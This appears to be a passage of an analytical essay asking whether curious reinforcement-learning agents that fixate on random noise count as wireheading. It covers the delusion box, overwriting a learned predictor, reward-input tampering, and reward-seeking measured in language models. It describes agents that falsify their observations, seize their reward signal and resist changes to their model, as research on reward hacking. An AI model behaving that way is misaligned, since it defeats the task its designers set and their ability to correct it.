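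Whether the comparison holds depends on which features of the world are relevant when the task is to learn. Everitt and colleagues offer a loose test of the relationship between relevant features and the reward function's input, which is to imagine changing one of those features and ask how this would affect the input.

Suppose the relevant features are the positions of walls and doors. An agent with its camera against the television screen would not notice if somebody moved a door behind it. Neither would an agent facing a blank wall, and no designer would call that tampering. An agent can look at only one thing at a time, so on this reading the television is an unhelpful thing to look at.

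Perhaps the agent should learn about everything. If so, the television is one of the things it should study, and an image of static is an accurate observation of a screen showing static. Even a photograph held in front of the lens is another object to study. On this reading, input tampering is almost impossible for a curious agent unless it damages the camera.

The stated purpose of Burda and colleagues suggests a third reading, in which the relevant feature is how much the agent still has to learn from what it sees. The designer relies on large errors to indicate that there is a lot to learn, but each press of the remote control produces a large error when there is nothing to learn. If the screen fills the view, the error is also the same whether the rest of the room is familiar or new. The relationship between the reward's input and the relevant feature therefore seems broken, and this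 is the strongest argument for calling the behavior tampering.

But by the same argument, an agent that walks up to a tree would also be tampering with its reward, because it too moves from a place where errors indicate something to learn to a place where they do not. The diagrams do not distinguish the two cases, since in both a path leads from the agent's decision through the noise to the reward. The answer depends on whether the noise belongs in the circle for the state of the world or in the circle for the relationship between world and observation, and Everitt and colleagues leave that choice to the modeller.

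One test for tampering is whether the reward worked properly before the agent acted. The reward function counts diamonds correctly until the agent tapes a fake diamond to its lens. The formula for prediction error, by contrast, gives too much reward for every random event, so it was already wrong about channel changes before the agent pressed the button. By this test, the remote control is a case of gaming. Pressing the button also does no lasting damage, because once the agent leaves the television and enters an unfamiliar corridor, its reward again falls as it learns.

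Metoyer's distinction between farming and tampering supports this verdict. In farming, an agent repeats a rewarding cycle in the world, such as dropping a key and picking it up again because each pick-up relieves a simulated need. His tampering action changes the record of needs that the reward function takes as input, which makes it input tampering in the terms of Everitt and colleagues. Pressing a remote control over and over is closer to farming. The agent controls the key just as fully as it controls the television, so control cannot be what distinguishes tampering from farming.

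For Majha and colleagues, pressing the button on the remote control seems not to count as wireheading, because a dualistic agent with the same button would press it too. But they loosely describe observations as the part of the world that directly affects the agent's sensors, which includes light from the screen. Changing the channel would then act on an observation and count as wireheading. They call the boundary between state and observation a difficult modelling choice. The comparison with the dualistic agent is probably the better guide, since the loose description would also make it wireheading for an agent to switch on a lamp in a dark room.

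An agent may build its own noise machine, but the extra effort does not by itself make this tampering. A flickering lamp on a table is another source of random events that the formula rewards too highly, and the agent can walk away from it. If the agent instead fixes the lamp to its own head, so close to the lens that it drowns out everything else, it can no longer see new corridors, so they stop producing errors that fall with learning. The lamp then has the same effect as the taped pictures, and this is input tampering. Dimmer lamps would spoil only part of the view, and there is no obvious brightness at which tampering begins. *Defining AI wireheading*, an essay that looks for a definition through examples, accepts from the outset that some intermediate cases will stay ambiguous.

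### Static in the camera and a predictor that always errs

Working the camera cable loose has the same effect as the lamp on the head. Events in the room no longer change the image, so the relationship has failed no matter how one describes the relevant features.

*Clarifying wireheading terminology* describes input tampering as giving the reward function the inputs it would receive in an actual desirable world. For a curious agent, the desirable situation is an unexplored place, which would supply a stream of badly predicted images. Static from a loose cable is also such a stream. One might object that the reward function has received no false information, since it is supposed to measure how badly the predictor does, and the predictor does badly on static. But the designer wanted it to measure errors about the world, not about a loose cable.

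A curious agent cannot fake its input as easily as the agents in the usual examples. Majha and colleagues suppose that an agent which controls its observations will pick the most rewarding one and show itself that one forever. A picture of diamonds can fool a program that counts diamonds indefinitely, but a curious agent's predictor soon learns any fixed picture, and the reward runs out. The agent needs a supply of fresh randomness, and it gets no more reward by tampering with its camera than by finding randomness in the world. The screen of 200 random pixels gives a reward of 50 per frame whether the pixels come from a television or from a loose cable.

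Overwriting the predictor removes this limit and makes the noise unnecessary. Suppose the new predictor forecasts 1,000 for every pixel while the agent faces a blank screen whose 200 pixels are all 0. The squared error is 200 × 1,000² = 200 million per frame, even though every frame is perfectly predictable.

Everitt and colleagues do not discuss predictors of this kind, but their definition extends to them. The formula for prediction error contains the predictor, so the predictor's settings are also settings of the reward function, like a and b in the rocks-and-diamonds grid. The designer expects these settings to change, but only through training that improves the forecasts, so an agent that overwrites them is tampering with the reward function. The agent must also keep further training from repairing the predictor, just as the agent on the grid has to avoid the user. If we instead treat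 the forecast as an input to a reward function that only subtracts and squares, overwriting the settings is input tampering. It is less clear how to classify an agent that influences its predictor only by choosing what the predictor trains on.

### Whether a wirehead has to seek reward

None of these definitions depends on why the agent acts as it does. For Everitt and colleagues, an agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can do so and the event increases its reward. They leave open what sort of agent could act on such a goal. Majha and colleagues base their definition on behaviour, although they say they are mainly interested in cases where wireheading is the rational choice for the agent. In ordinary use, "wirehead" also suggests that the agent is after the reward itself. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a reward-seeking motivation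 as one that favours actions the agent believes will lead to high reward. It presents this as a way of predicting what a system does and makes no claim about what goes on inside the system.

Planning agents can fit this description. Majha and colleagues simulated an agent on grids of 7 to 20 squares a side. At each step, it searched through possible futures and chose the action with the highest expected reward. One square gave access to the agent's own workings. In one version, stepping on it set all later rewards to about 10¹⁶. In others, stepping on it altered the reward function, the observations or the observation function. The researchers did not simulate the two routes through beliefs. When the search looked far enough ahead, the agent consistently headed for the square because it foresaw the reward. With less computing power, it sometimes missed the opportunity.

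*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* explains how an ideal agent that learns its goal from evidence could come to behave the same way. People send the agent a large reward to show that something in the world has pleased them. The agent may conclude that sending the reward is what pleased them, and no observation can disprove this.

The agents in the maze, by contrast, pressed the remote control because training had strengthened that response. The neural network that chose their actions did not calculate prediction errors or compare possible futures.

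Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has argued that reward shapes an agent during training but is generally not what the trained agent aims at. *Two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* takes up this claim. Suppose a robot gets a reward each time it puts litter in a bin. When the reward arrives, its network is responding to litter and bins, so training strengthens those responses. If the robot later discovers a button that delivers reward directly, nothing in its training has given it a reason to press it. Likewise, an agent that had always explored corridors would have no reason to go looking for a television. If wireheading requires seeking reward, then most agents stuck at a television are not wireheads, and neither is an agent that stumbles on a way to overwrite its predictor and keeps doing it out of habit.

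In *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion of Turner's claim, the pseudonymous writer Gwern objects that an algorithm that does not plan can still produce an agent that pursues reward. Gwern's example is a choice between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network learns to choose the left lever, and it keeps doing so if training stops and the rewards are then swapped. A network with a memory, trained in the same way but given the history of its rewards, learns to track the reward. After a swap it picks the wrong lever a few times, say five, and then switches, even though its weights have not changed.

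The same test would work on a curious agent. Burda and colleagues' network worked directly from images, so it resembles Gwern's simple network. If the designer stopped its training and then changed the formula so that static earned no reward, the network would presumably keep pressing the remote control. A network that also received its past rewards might learn to stop. *Two notions of a goal* adds that learning and acting are separate only in agents whose training has ended. A curious agent normally keeps training while it explores, so its behaviour will eventually follow the reward, whatever it aims at.

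Another participant in the discussion, who has studied dopamine, accepts Turner's claim for agents that act from habit but expects capable planners to pursue reward. People fit this view poorly, since they plan but usually say they would refuse to enter a machine that simulates a perfectly rewarding life. The participant explains this by saying that people estimate their future rewards badly, but does not know how to test whether people aim at reward.

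In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured reward-seeking directly in language models. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy read that the grader, the program that scores the model's answers, prefers one style of code and that the company's leadership prefers another. The other copy read the reverse. If each copy then writes code in the style its grader supposedly prefers, the model is acting on its beliefs about what earns reward. The researchers applied this test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more than early ones did, while their response to the other authorities changed comparatively little. This counts against the general claim that training by reward never produces reward-seekers.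 But these models had read about graders and could form beliefs about them, which an agent that sees only images of a maze cannot do. Højmark and colleagues also point out that a model can exploit its reward through a narrow habit, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about reward at all. An agent stuck at a television probably has a habit of this kind.

Metoyer's experiment shows that an agent can tamper without being good at collecting reward. His agents had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal, and they succeeded in 71 of 80 training runs. When he added the reset action, they succeeded in only 2 of 80, although they could have earned more reward by completing the task. In the best solutions he found, the agent uses the reset action once or twice and still reaches the goal, for a total of at least 1.46, while the trained agents collected about 0.7.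 Their choices remained close to random, and when needs grew slowly they used the reset action less often than a random agent would. They tampered with their reward input in the sense of Everitt and colleagues, but it would be odd to describe them as pursuing reward.

How an agent gets its reward and whether it is seeking reward are therefore separate questions. A planner could walk to the rustling leaves purely because it expects a large prediction error there, and another agent could overwrite its predictor out of habit. If wireheading were defined by motive alone, the planner would count as a wirehead and the agent that overwrote its predictor would not. That definition would also leave open whether the rats that gave rise to the word were wireheads, since they may have pressed the lever out of habit after it had brought them reward.

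## The delusion box, and which agents would use it

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) study agents that weigh every possible future and take the action with the highest expected value, so their behaviour follows from what they value rather than from habit. Ring and Orseau give four such agents a device for falsifying their own observations and ask which would keep using it. They conclude that three would, and that the fourth, which seeks knowledge, would not. They say that an agent that seeks surprise, which is close to what a curious agent is rewarded for, would not keep using it either. Curious agents therefore seem unlikely to wirehead in a world without randomness, which the argument assumes.

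### A device that rewrites observations

The four agents are variants of AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined. AIXI treats every possible world as a program that takes actions as input and produces observations as output. Each program q has a prior probability ρ(q), and the agent discards any program whose output disagrees with what it has observed. The prior probabilities of the remaining programs add up to ρ(h), where h is the history of actions and observations so far. No computer could carry out this calculation in full, but Ring and Orseau use such an agent because they want to know the best strategy, and only an uncomputable agent is certain to find it.

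A utility function u gives each history a number, which does the work of a reward. A horizon function w sets how much each future step counts. The value of a history is then

V(h) = w × u(h) + maxₐ Σ ρ(o | h, a) × V(h, a, o)

For each action a, the agent averages over the observations o that might follow, then takes the action with the highest average. The four agents differ only in u and w.

Ring and Orseau then place a delusion box between the agent and the rest of the world, which they call the inner environment. When the inner environment produces an observation oᵉ, the agent receives

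o = d(oᵉ)

With each action, the agent chooses both a program d for the box and an ordinary action, such as a step to the left, for the inner environment. At first d passes every observation on unchanged, but the agent can replace it with a program that, for instance, turns every image into a picture of diamonds. The agent doesn't know in advance that the box exists and has to find out by exploring. P(box) is the probability it currently assigns to the box existing.

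The box stands for the control a capable agent would probably gain over its immediate surroundings, including what reaches its sensors. Everitt and colleagues (2021) list it as an example of reward-input tampering, alongside a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug makes the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. Hibbard, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), calls the box, in a sense, a formalization of wireheading. He also cautions that the arguments given by Ring and Orseau, who present most of their results as "statements" with "arguments", are not complete proofs.

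### Reward, goals and correct predictions

The reward-seeking agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, and its utility is that reward. All steps up to a fixed horizon count equally. Since the reward passes through the box with the rest of the observation, the agent can program the box to set the reward to 1 at every step.

An agent that is unsure whether the box exists faces a gamble. If it tries to use the box, it gets 1 per step in worlds that have one and at least 0 in worlds that don't, so the attempt is worth at least P(box). Suppose that it would otherwise earn an average reward of r per step in worlds with a box. In worlds without one it can earn at most 1, so ignoring the box is worth at most P(box) × r + 1 − P(box). Using the box is certainly better when

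P(box) > P(box) × r + 1 − P(box)

which rearranges to

P(box) > 1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or two-thirds.

| P(box) | Using the box is worth at least | Ignoring it is worth at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The agent may switch before reaching this threshold, because the calculation assumes the worst case with the box and the best case without it. An agent that already does well needs more certainty, and with r = 0.9 the threshold rises to 0.91. But exploration can bring P(box) as close to 1 as necessary, so the agent ends up using the box for any r below 1. Hibbard points out that the argument does not depend on how the agent arrives at its probabilities, so a different way of learning would not protect it. The agent can also falsify the reward alone and still observe everything else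 accurately.

The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 once, when its observations meet the definition of its goal, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose the real route to the goal takes 10 steps, while the box can display the required observations in 3. If P(box) is the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, using the box is worth at least P(box) × 2⁻³ and the real route at most 2⁻¹⁰. The agent switches to the box once P(box) exceeds 2⁻⁷, which is less than 1 per cent. So when the real goal is far away, the agent will use the box even if it thinks the box is unlikely to exist.

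The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 for every observation it predicts correctly. It can program the box to show the same image forever and never be wrong. Ring and Orseau argue that it will become convinced that the box exists before it understands the world outside the box. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining worlds, weighted by their probability, so the agent makes roughly −log₂ ρ(q) mistakes before it settles on world q. If the worlds with a box have a combined prior of 1/8, the agent will be convinced that there is a box after about 3 mistakes. If the true world has a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the agent would make about 100 mistakes before identifying it, and it can avoid most of them by using the box first.

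### Why knowledge and surprise resist the box

Ring and Orseau give their knowledge-seeking agent the utility u(h) = −ρ(h) and count it only at a single step some way in the future. Since ρ(h) is the combined prior of the worlds the agent has not yet ruled out, the agent does best by ruling out as many as it can before that step.

Suppose the agent starts with 16 equally likely worlds, half of which contain a delusion box. Within each half, the worlds differ in which of two objects is behind each of three doors. Finding the box rules out eight worlds and lowers ρ(h) from 1 to 1/2. Opening the three doors lowers it to 1/4, then 1/8, then 1/16. The agent could instead program the box to display pictures of open doors, but these would look the same in all eight remaining worlds, so they would rule out none and ρ(h) would stay at 1/2.

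Ring and Orseau's general argument has the same form. Nothing the agent sends to the box can bring ρ(h) below the combined prior of all the worlds that contain a box, but observing the inner environment can bring it down towards the prior of the true world. They claim only that the agent will not use the box *consistently*, so it may still try it. The argument strictly covers a version of the agent that plans with full knowledge of the true world, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

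Orseau put the idea more simply in a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. He said an agent can fake rewards but not new knowledge, because "it already knows what it would introduce".

Later in their paper, while discussing agents that try to survive, Ring and Orseau consider the surprise-seeking agent, which gets a utility of 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction. They state that it, too, cannot use the box to maximise its utility. They give no separate argument, but one is easy to supply. In a deterministic world, the box's output depends only on the program d, which the agent wrote, and the observation oᵉ that goes in. If the agent can predict oᵉ, it can calculate the output and isn't surprised. If it can't, the surprise comes from the inner environment, and the agent would have had it without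 the box. The box can't add surprise, but it can reduce it, because d can turn different observations into the same one.

ρ(h) is the product of the probabilities that the agent gave to each observation just before it arrived. Its negative logarithm is therefore the sum of their surprisals, so the lower ρ(h) is, the greater the total surprise. In a deterministic world, the agent can be surprised only because it doesn't yet know which world it is in, so collecting surprises is the same as gaining knowledge.

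A real agent could fail to predict the output of a program it had chosen for the box, even if the program involved no randomness. For example, it could program the box to show the digits of π but have a predictor too simple to learn them. Ring and Orseau's agents don't have this problem because they can run any program internally.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general artificial intelligence. Hibbard objects that such an agent's utility function is very specialised, and designers will want agents for many other purposes. He adds that resisting the delusion box does not make an agent safe, since it may still take harmful actions to achieve its goal.

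### Two kinds of uncertainty

Orseau fully developed the agent in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011). He described it as completely autonomous because it needs no teacher to define its rewards, and proved that it explores optimally in the long run. In the MIRI interview two years later, he explained that the agent works only in deterministic environments. In other environments, it may mistake noise for information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever", which he said one could well consider "self-delusion".

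Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, a master's thesis supervised by Hutter and Jan Leike, shows where the mistake comes from. The agent now considers a set of hypotheses about the world. Each hypothesis ν has a weight w(ν), the agent's degree of belief in it, and gives the next observation e a probability ν(e). The agent's own forecast is the weighted average

ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) × ν(e)

An agent may forecast a probability between 0 and 1 because it is unsure which hypothesis is true, or because it is sure of a hypothesis that describes a random process.

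Suppose an agent has two coins. It knows that one is fair and that the other has the same face on both sides, but it doesn't know which face. Before the first toss, ξ(heads) is 1/2 for both coins, so the first result has a surprisal of 1 bit for each. That toss shows the agent which face the trick coin has, so the second toss of that coin has no surprisal. The agent learns nothing new about the fair coin, and its second toss still has a surprisal of 1 bit. In a deterministic world every coin is a trick coin, so an agent that seeks surprise never wastes time tossing a fair one.

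Two utility functions now come apart:

surprisal = −log₂ ξ(e)

information gain = Ent(w) − Ent(w | e)

Here Ent(w) is the entropy of the agent's beliefs, −Σ w(ν) log₂ w(ν), and Ent(w | e) is their entropy after the agent updates on the observation e. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight w(ν) by ν(e) / ξ(e), so a hypothesis gains weight if it gave the observation a higher probability than the average forecast did.

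The surprisal utility is the reward formula of Burda and colleagues, with an ideal forecaster in place of a neural network. An agent that maximises it is an idealised version of the curious agent at the television. Aslanides compares this utility to Schmidhuber's curiosity, but the comparison fits only Schmidhuber's early scheme, which rewarded raw prediction error, not his 1991 proposal.

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) repaired the knowledge-seeking agent by making information gain its goal. They call the new version KL-KSA, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) traces agents that maximise information gain back to a 1995 paper by Storck and colleagues, so the goal was not entirely new.

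### A door and a screen

An agent stands between a closed door and a screen. The door hides a wall that is either red or blue, and the agent considers both colors equally likely. The screen shows one of 256 images, picked at random each time the agent looks, and the agent already knows that all 256 are equally likely.

When the agent opens the door and sees red, the surprisal is 1 bit, because ξ(e) was 1/2. The information gain is also 1 bit, because the entropy of the agent's beliefs falls from 1 bit to 0. Opening the door again yields 0 bits under either measure.

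Each image on the screen has a probability of 1/256, so its surprisal is log₂ 256 = 8 bits. But the image is equally likely under the hypotheses "red wall" and "blue wall", so Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by (1/256) / (1/256) = 1, and the beliefs don't change. The information gain is 0 on this look and every later one.

| What the agent does | Surprisal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the door for the first time | 1 bit | 1 bit |
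| Opens the door again | 0 | 0 |
| Looks at the screen, each time | 8 bits | 0 |

After 100 looks, the screen has yielded 800 bits of surprisal, while the door can never yield more than 1. An agent with little time would look at the screen without opening the door first, because one look yields eight times as much.

The two measures are related by a formula that holds for any set of hypotheses:

average surprisal = Σ w(ν) × H(ν) + Σ w(ν) × D(ν‖ξ)

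In the first sum, H(ν) is the entropy of the next observation if hypothesis ν is true, so this sum is the noise the agent expects. Aslanides shows that the second sum is the expected information gain. It is large when the hypotheses' predictions for the next observation differ widely, and zero when they are all the same. For the first opening of the door, the first sum is 0 and the second is 1. For each look at the screen, they are 8 and 0.

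The agent can calculate the second sum in this split by averaging over its own hypotheses, whereas Achiam and Sastry's similar split requires the true probabilities. The agent does need an explicit list of hypotheses that includes the true one, which a neural network that outputs a single forecast does not have.

An agent that maximises information gain will still watch noise for a while if it doesn't yet know that it is noise. Suppose a coin is either fair or has two heads, and the agent considers both equally likely. The first toss has an average surprisal of 0.81 bits, of which 0.5 bits is expected noise and 0.31 bits is expected information gain, so the toss is worth watching. If the coin lands tails, it must be fair, and the agent can learn nothing more about it from later tosses. Likewise, KL-KSA would examine an unfamiliar television until it had worked out that the static follows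 no pattern.

A single observation can produce negative information gain. If the agent is 90 per cent sure of one hypothesis and then sees something nine times as likely under the only alternative, it ends up at 50–50. The entropy of its beliefs rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, so it receives a penalty of 0.53 bits for learning that it was overconfident. This does not discourage the agent from looking, because the gain it expects before an observation is never negative.

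Information gain is also limited, because an agent cannot expect to remove more uncertainty than it started with. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis on ideal agents, notes that the total value of information gain stays finite over an infinite future if the agent's initial beliefs have finite entropy. Surprisal, by contrast, needs discounting to keep its total finite.

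The same thesis confirms that the two goals coincide in deterministic worlds, but it also describes a case in which surprisal misleads an agent even without a noisy screen. The agent has two actions, and either may end the world before anything appears. One action produces a symbol with probability 0.1, and the symbol reveals which of two worlds the agent is in. The other produces a symbol with probability 0.5, but the symbol is the same in both worlds. If the agent counts only the surprisal of symbols that appear, it values the revealing action at 0.1 × log₂ 20 ≈ 0.43 bits and the useless one at 0.5 × log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits, so it chooses the useless one.

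Orseau and colleagues show that KL-KSA does not treat noise as information, and that it eventually learns to predict even the consequences of actions it never takes. It also avoids traps it could not escape, because it would have little left to learn there. By contrast, Orseau said in the MIRI interview that an agent that wanted only to predict its future might jump into such a trap, because every observation there would be the same whatever it did.

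### Hooked on noise

Aslanides wrote software called AIXIjs that runs small, approximate versions of these agents in a web browser. In the demonstration "Hooked on Noise", an agent moves through a maze of square tiles, one of which produces random observations and no reward. He tested KL-KSA and two surprise-seeking agents, one with surprisal as its utility and the other with −ξ(e), which also favours improbable observations but can never rise above 0.

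Both surprise-seeking agents got stuck on the noise and failed to explore the maze, while KL-KSA explored normally. Capping the utility therefore did not help. In the example of the door and the screen, −ξ(e) gives a fully predictable observation a utility of −1, the first opening of the door −0.5 and each image on the screen about −0.004, so the agent still prefers the screen at every look. Better reasoning would not have helped either. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), a survey of the same family of agents, reports that the implementations of the knowledge-seeking agents differ from that of an ordinary reward-seeking agent only in their utility functions.

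Aslanides also tested the agents with milder randomness, in a 10-by-10 maze with a dispenser that gave out reward with probability 0.75. When the agents modelled each tile separately, he found a "remarkable difference" between KL-KSA and the surprise-seekers. KL-KSA had visited every reachable tile long before step 200 and was still exploring, because it had a little left to learn about where dispensers might be.

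AIXIjs also includes a wireheading demonstration, in which a reward-seeking agent looks for a dispenser in a maze that contains a self-modification tile. The agent plans six steps ahead. It searches normally until the tile is within that range, then heads straight for it. Once it reaches the tile, every observation carries the maximum reward, so the agent no longer has any incentive to do anything useful.

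In both demonstrations, the agent finds one special tile and neglects the rest of the maze. But the self-modification tile changes everything the agent observes afterwards, wherever it goes. The noise tile does not alter the agent, whose observations elsewhere in the maze remain accurate.

### A box that can produce noise

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard adds a condition to Ring and Orseau's result. He writes that a knowledge-seeking agent may prefer real observations if the box's programs cannot generate all observations at random with equal probability. Ring and Orseau's function d meets this condition because it always turns the same input into the same output.

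Neither Hibbard nor Ring and Orseau work out what happens if the box can also draw random numbers. A box that could emit noise would serve a surprise-seeking agent just as a box that emits reward serves a reward-seeking one. This inference goes beyond their arguments, though Orseau's remark about the detuned television comes close to it.

With 256 possible observations, the average surprisal of the next one can't exceed 8 bits, and it reaches 8 only if all 256 are equally likely. A box that picks among them at random therefore gives the agent the highest utility possible in any world at every step, just as a constant reward of 1 does for the reward-seeking agent. The same threshold applies if we divide average surprisal by 8, so that it runs from 0 to 1 like a reward. An agent that expects 4 bits per step from the inner environment then has r = 0.5, and it will use the noise box once P(box)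 exceeds two-thirds.

Ring and Orseau's surprise-seeking agent gets 1 for every failed prediction, so with the box it would get 1 on an average of 255 of every 256 steps. Their original knowledge-seeking agent would also use the box if its hypotheses included random worlds, because each random image would divide ρ(h) by 256 without teaching the agent anything. KL-KSA would try the box, work out that the output was random, and stop using it.

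The comparison with the television is less exact. Both the television and a box that emits noise give the agent a reward of 8 bits per look, but the box does so by replacing an accurate observation with an inaccurate one. With the box, the agent sees static when there is a corridor in front of it, whereas the television's screen really is showing static.

The box need not deceive the agent either, since the agent wrote the program and knows what it does. Hibbard similarly notes that watching a film does not change his beliefs about the real world, because he knows the film is make-believe. A reward-seeking agent can likewise use the box while knowing that it has achieved nothing, but its utility function does not depend on this knowledge. It still receives a reward of 1, which is supposed to indicate a success that has not happened, just as the GPS receiver in Everitt and colleagues' example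 shows the car in the wrong place.

The utility function of an agent watching the television receives no such false report. The image did appear, and its probability was 1 in 256, so the surprisal of 8 bits is correct.

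## Does it matter that the reward comes from the agent's own predictor?

If an agent receives 8 bits of surprisal as its reward for an image on the screen, an agent with a different forecast would have received a different reward for the same image. The main argument for calling a curious agent a wirehead is that it seems to supply part of its own reward, because the reward depends on its forecast.

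### Rewards from inside the agent

An internal source of reward isn't enough to make an agent a wirehead, because ordinary rewards have one too. Textbooks usually show reward coming from the environment. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, call this picture seriously misleading for anyone who wants to compare learning programs with animals. In their diagram, the organism contains both the part that learns and an internal environment that produces the reward. When a rat eats, its dopamine system produces the reward. On this view, all rewards are internal, and a rat's reward comes from much the same place whether it eats or presses Olds and Milner's lever.

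An experiment by Singh and colleagues also counts against the weaker claim that a sound reward must at least depend on the outside world. They simulated an agent on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's fitness, a stand-in for evolutionary success, went up by 1 on every step when it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness directly, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions that depended only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty, and measured the agent's fitness under each one over a lifetime of 75,000 steps.

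The best reward function gave the agent −0.05 when it was both hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when only hungry, 0.5 when neither and 1 when only thirsty. Every function that did better than the best copy of the fitness measure penalised thirst in a hungry agent. A reward that depends only on the agent's own condition can therefore serve its purpose better than a reward for the purpose itself. Singh and colleagues think evolution probably made play and exploration rewarding for similar reasons, because they helped animals reproduce.

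Thirst is still a condition of the body, and the agent cannot remove it by learning. In his essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes considers rewards that do depend on learning. He writes that in the textbook arrangement, the reward depends entirely on the world, and only the agent's estimate of future reward depends on its beliefs. He thinks that in the brain, the reward depends on both. When someone thinks of eating a salty cracker, a learned association predicts that the plan will lead to salt. The brainstem, which gets information about salt levels directly from the body, then rewards the thought if salt is low.

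Prediction error is a mixture of the same kind, since the observation comes from the world and the forecast from a learned model. Byrnes suggests that such mixtures may be a reasonable compromise for future AI systems, because human feedback is scarce and a purely learned reward is only as good as the model that produces it.

### A cure for wireheading that uses the agent's own model

Hibbard proposed basing rewards on the agent's own model to prevent wireheading. The proposal defines utility on the model of the environment that the agent learns from its observations and actions, rather than on the observations themselves, which the delusion box can fake. If such an agent considers taping a picture of diamonds over its lens, its model predicts a picture on the lens and no diamonds in the goal area, so the plan has no value.

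Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, compares this with his own reason for avoiding methamphetamine. He predicts from his model of the world that the drug would make him stop caring about his health and family, and he cares about them now.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, use a chess program to compare the two kinds of agent. They value an action a as follows:

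reward-seeking agent: Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × r

utility agent: Σ B(s | a) × u(s)

Here B(s | a) is the agent's probability that the action leads to state s, B(r | s) is its probability of receiving reward r in that state, and u(s) is the utility of the state. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and playing on wins 60 per cent of the time. Playing on is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to both agents. Now suppose the agent could alter its sensor to report a win while it loses on the board. Altering the sensor is worth 1 to the reward-seeking agent and −1 to the utility agent, because r does not appear in the utility agent's formula.

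Hibbard supported his proposal with examples and said that he had not proved it for any broad class of agents. Everitt and colleagues work out when it succeeds. In their version, the reward function takes as its input the agent's belief state, an internal summary of what the agent has seen and done. They find that this removes the incentive to falsify the input under the following conditions:

- The reward function must interpret the belief state correctly. One model might express 90 per cent confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that fits one of these models would encourage the opposite behaviour with the other.
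- The belief state must contain the facts that matter to the task. A model that learns to predict observations has no reason to keep track of the diamonds unless some possible observation would reveal where they are.
- The reward function must stay fixed, and the model must affect the world only through the agent's actions.
- The agent must plan as if its present model would guide all its later actions. If it foresees that the model will change, it may try to stop the change.

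Correct interpretation is probably the hardest requirement to meet. Everitt and Hutter point out that the designer of a neural network may be unable to read its internal states, and so unable to write a utility function for them. The model must also be accurate, though Hibbard thinks an agent with a poor model has more urgent problems than wireheading. It may, for example, injure itself by mistaking a dangerous object for a harmless one.

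A reward based on the agent's own model can therefore protect against wireheading, contrary to the argument for the comparison. But Hibbard's utility depends on what the model represents, such as diamonds in a goal area, so it becomes more accurate as the model improves. A reward for prediction error shrinks as the model improves, so a curious agent, unlike Hibbard's, might have a use for a bad model.

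### The path through the predictor

Let R(s; θ) be the curious agent's reward, where s is the situation, including what the agent has just done and seen, and θ stands for the settings of its predictor. Unlike a and b in the rocks-and-diamonds grid, θ changes all the time as the predictor trains on whatever the agent encounters. The agent's actions therefore affect its reward by two routes:

action → state → reward

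action → data → θ → later reward

In the diagrams of Everitt and colleagues, a path from a decision through the settings of the reward function to the reward is a sign that the agent may gain reward by tampering. The designer of an ordinary agent hopes it will not use this path, but the designer of a curious agent relies on it. If new data did not change the predictor's parameters θ, the reward in a familiar corridor would never fall and the agent would have no reason to move on. So a curious agent's influence on its later rewards through θ cannot by itself count as tampering.

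Everitt and colleagues base much of their analysis on three assumptions about the settings of a reward function, and a learned predictor violates one of them.

| Assumption | What it requires | Does a predictor meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Private | The settings affect the world only through the agent's actions | Normally yes |
| State-based | Given one version of the settings, the reward for a future step does not depend on what the settings have become by then | Yes for prediction error, no for learning progress |
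| Uninformative | The settings reveal nothing about how the world will change | No |

Learning progress fails the requirement of being state-based because it is the difference between the errors before and after an update to θ. Prediction error fails only the requirement of being uninformative, but it fails that completely. Everitt and colleagues add in a footnote that if the agent does not know the rules by which the world changes, those rules must not influence the reward function's settings. A predictor's settings do depend on those rules, because they are an estimate of them.

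One of the remedies proposed by Everitt and colleagues also cannot be used here. It requires that the agent's actions not affect the expected result of the process that trains the reward function, but what a predictor learns depends on where the agent goes. Everitt and colleagues leave the goals that arise from intrinsic objectives to future work, so their results do not show whether a curious agent has a reason to tamper.

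The reward for watching static comes entirely through the state of the world, not through θ. Even with a perfect predictor, the screen of 200 random pixels would give a reward of 50 per frame, so this reward doesn't depend on anything the predictor has failed to learn. Erasing what the predictor has learned about the rest of the maze would not increase the reward from the screen.

A correct forecast would end the reward, but no predictor can forecast static, which weakens the claim that static rewards the agent for its own shortcoming. The claim fits the digits of π better, since a stronger predictor could forecast them. Even then, the agent did not choose the size of its neural network, and watching the digits does not shrink the network.

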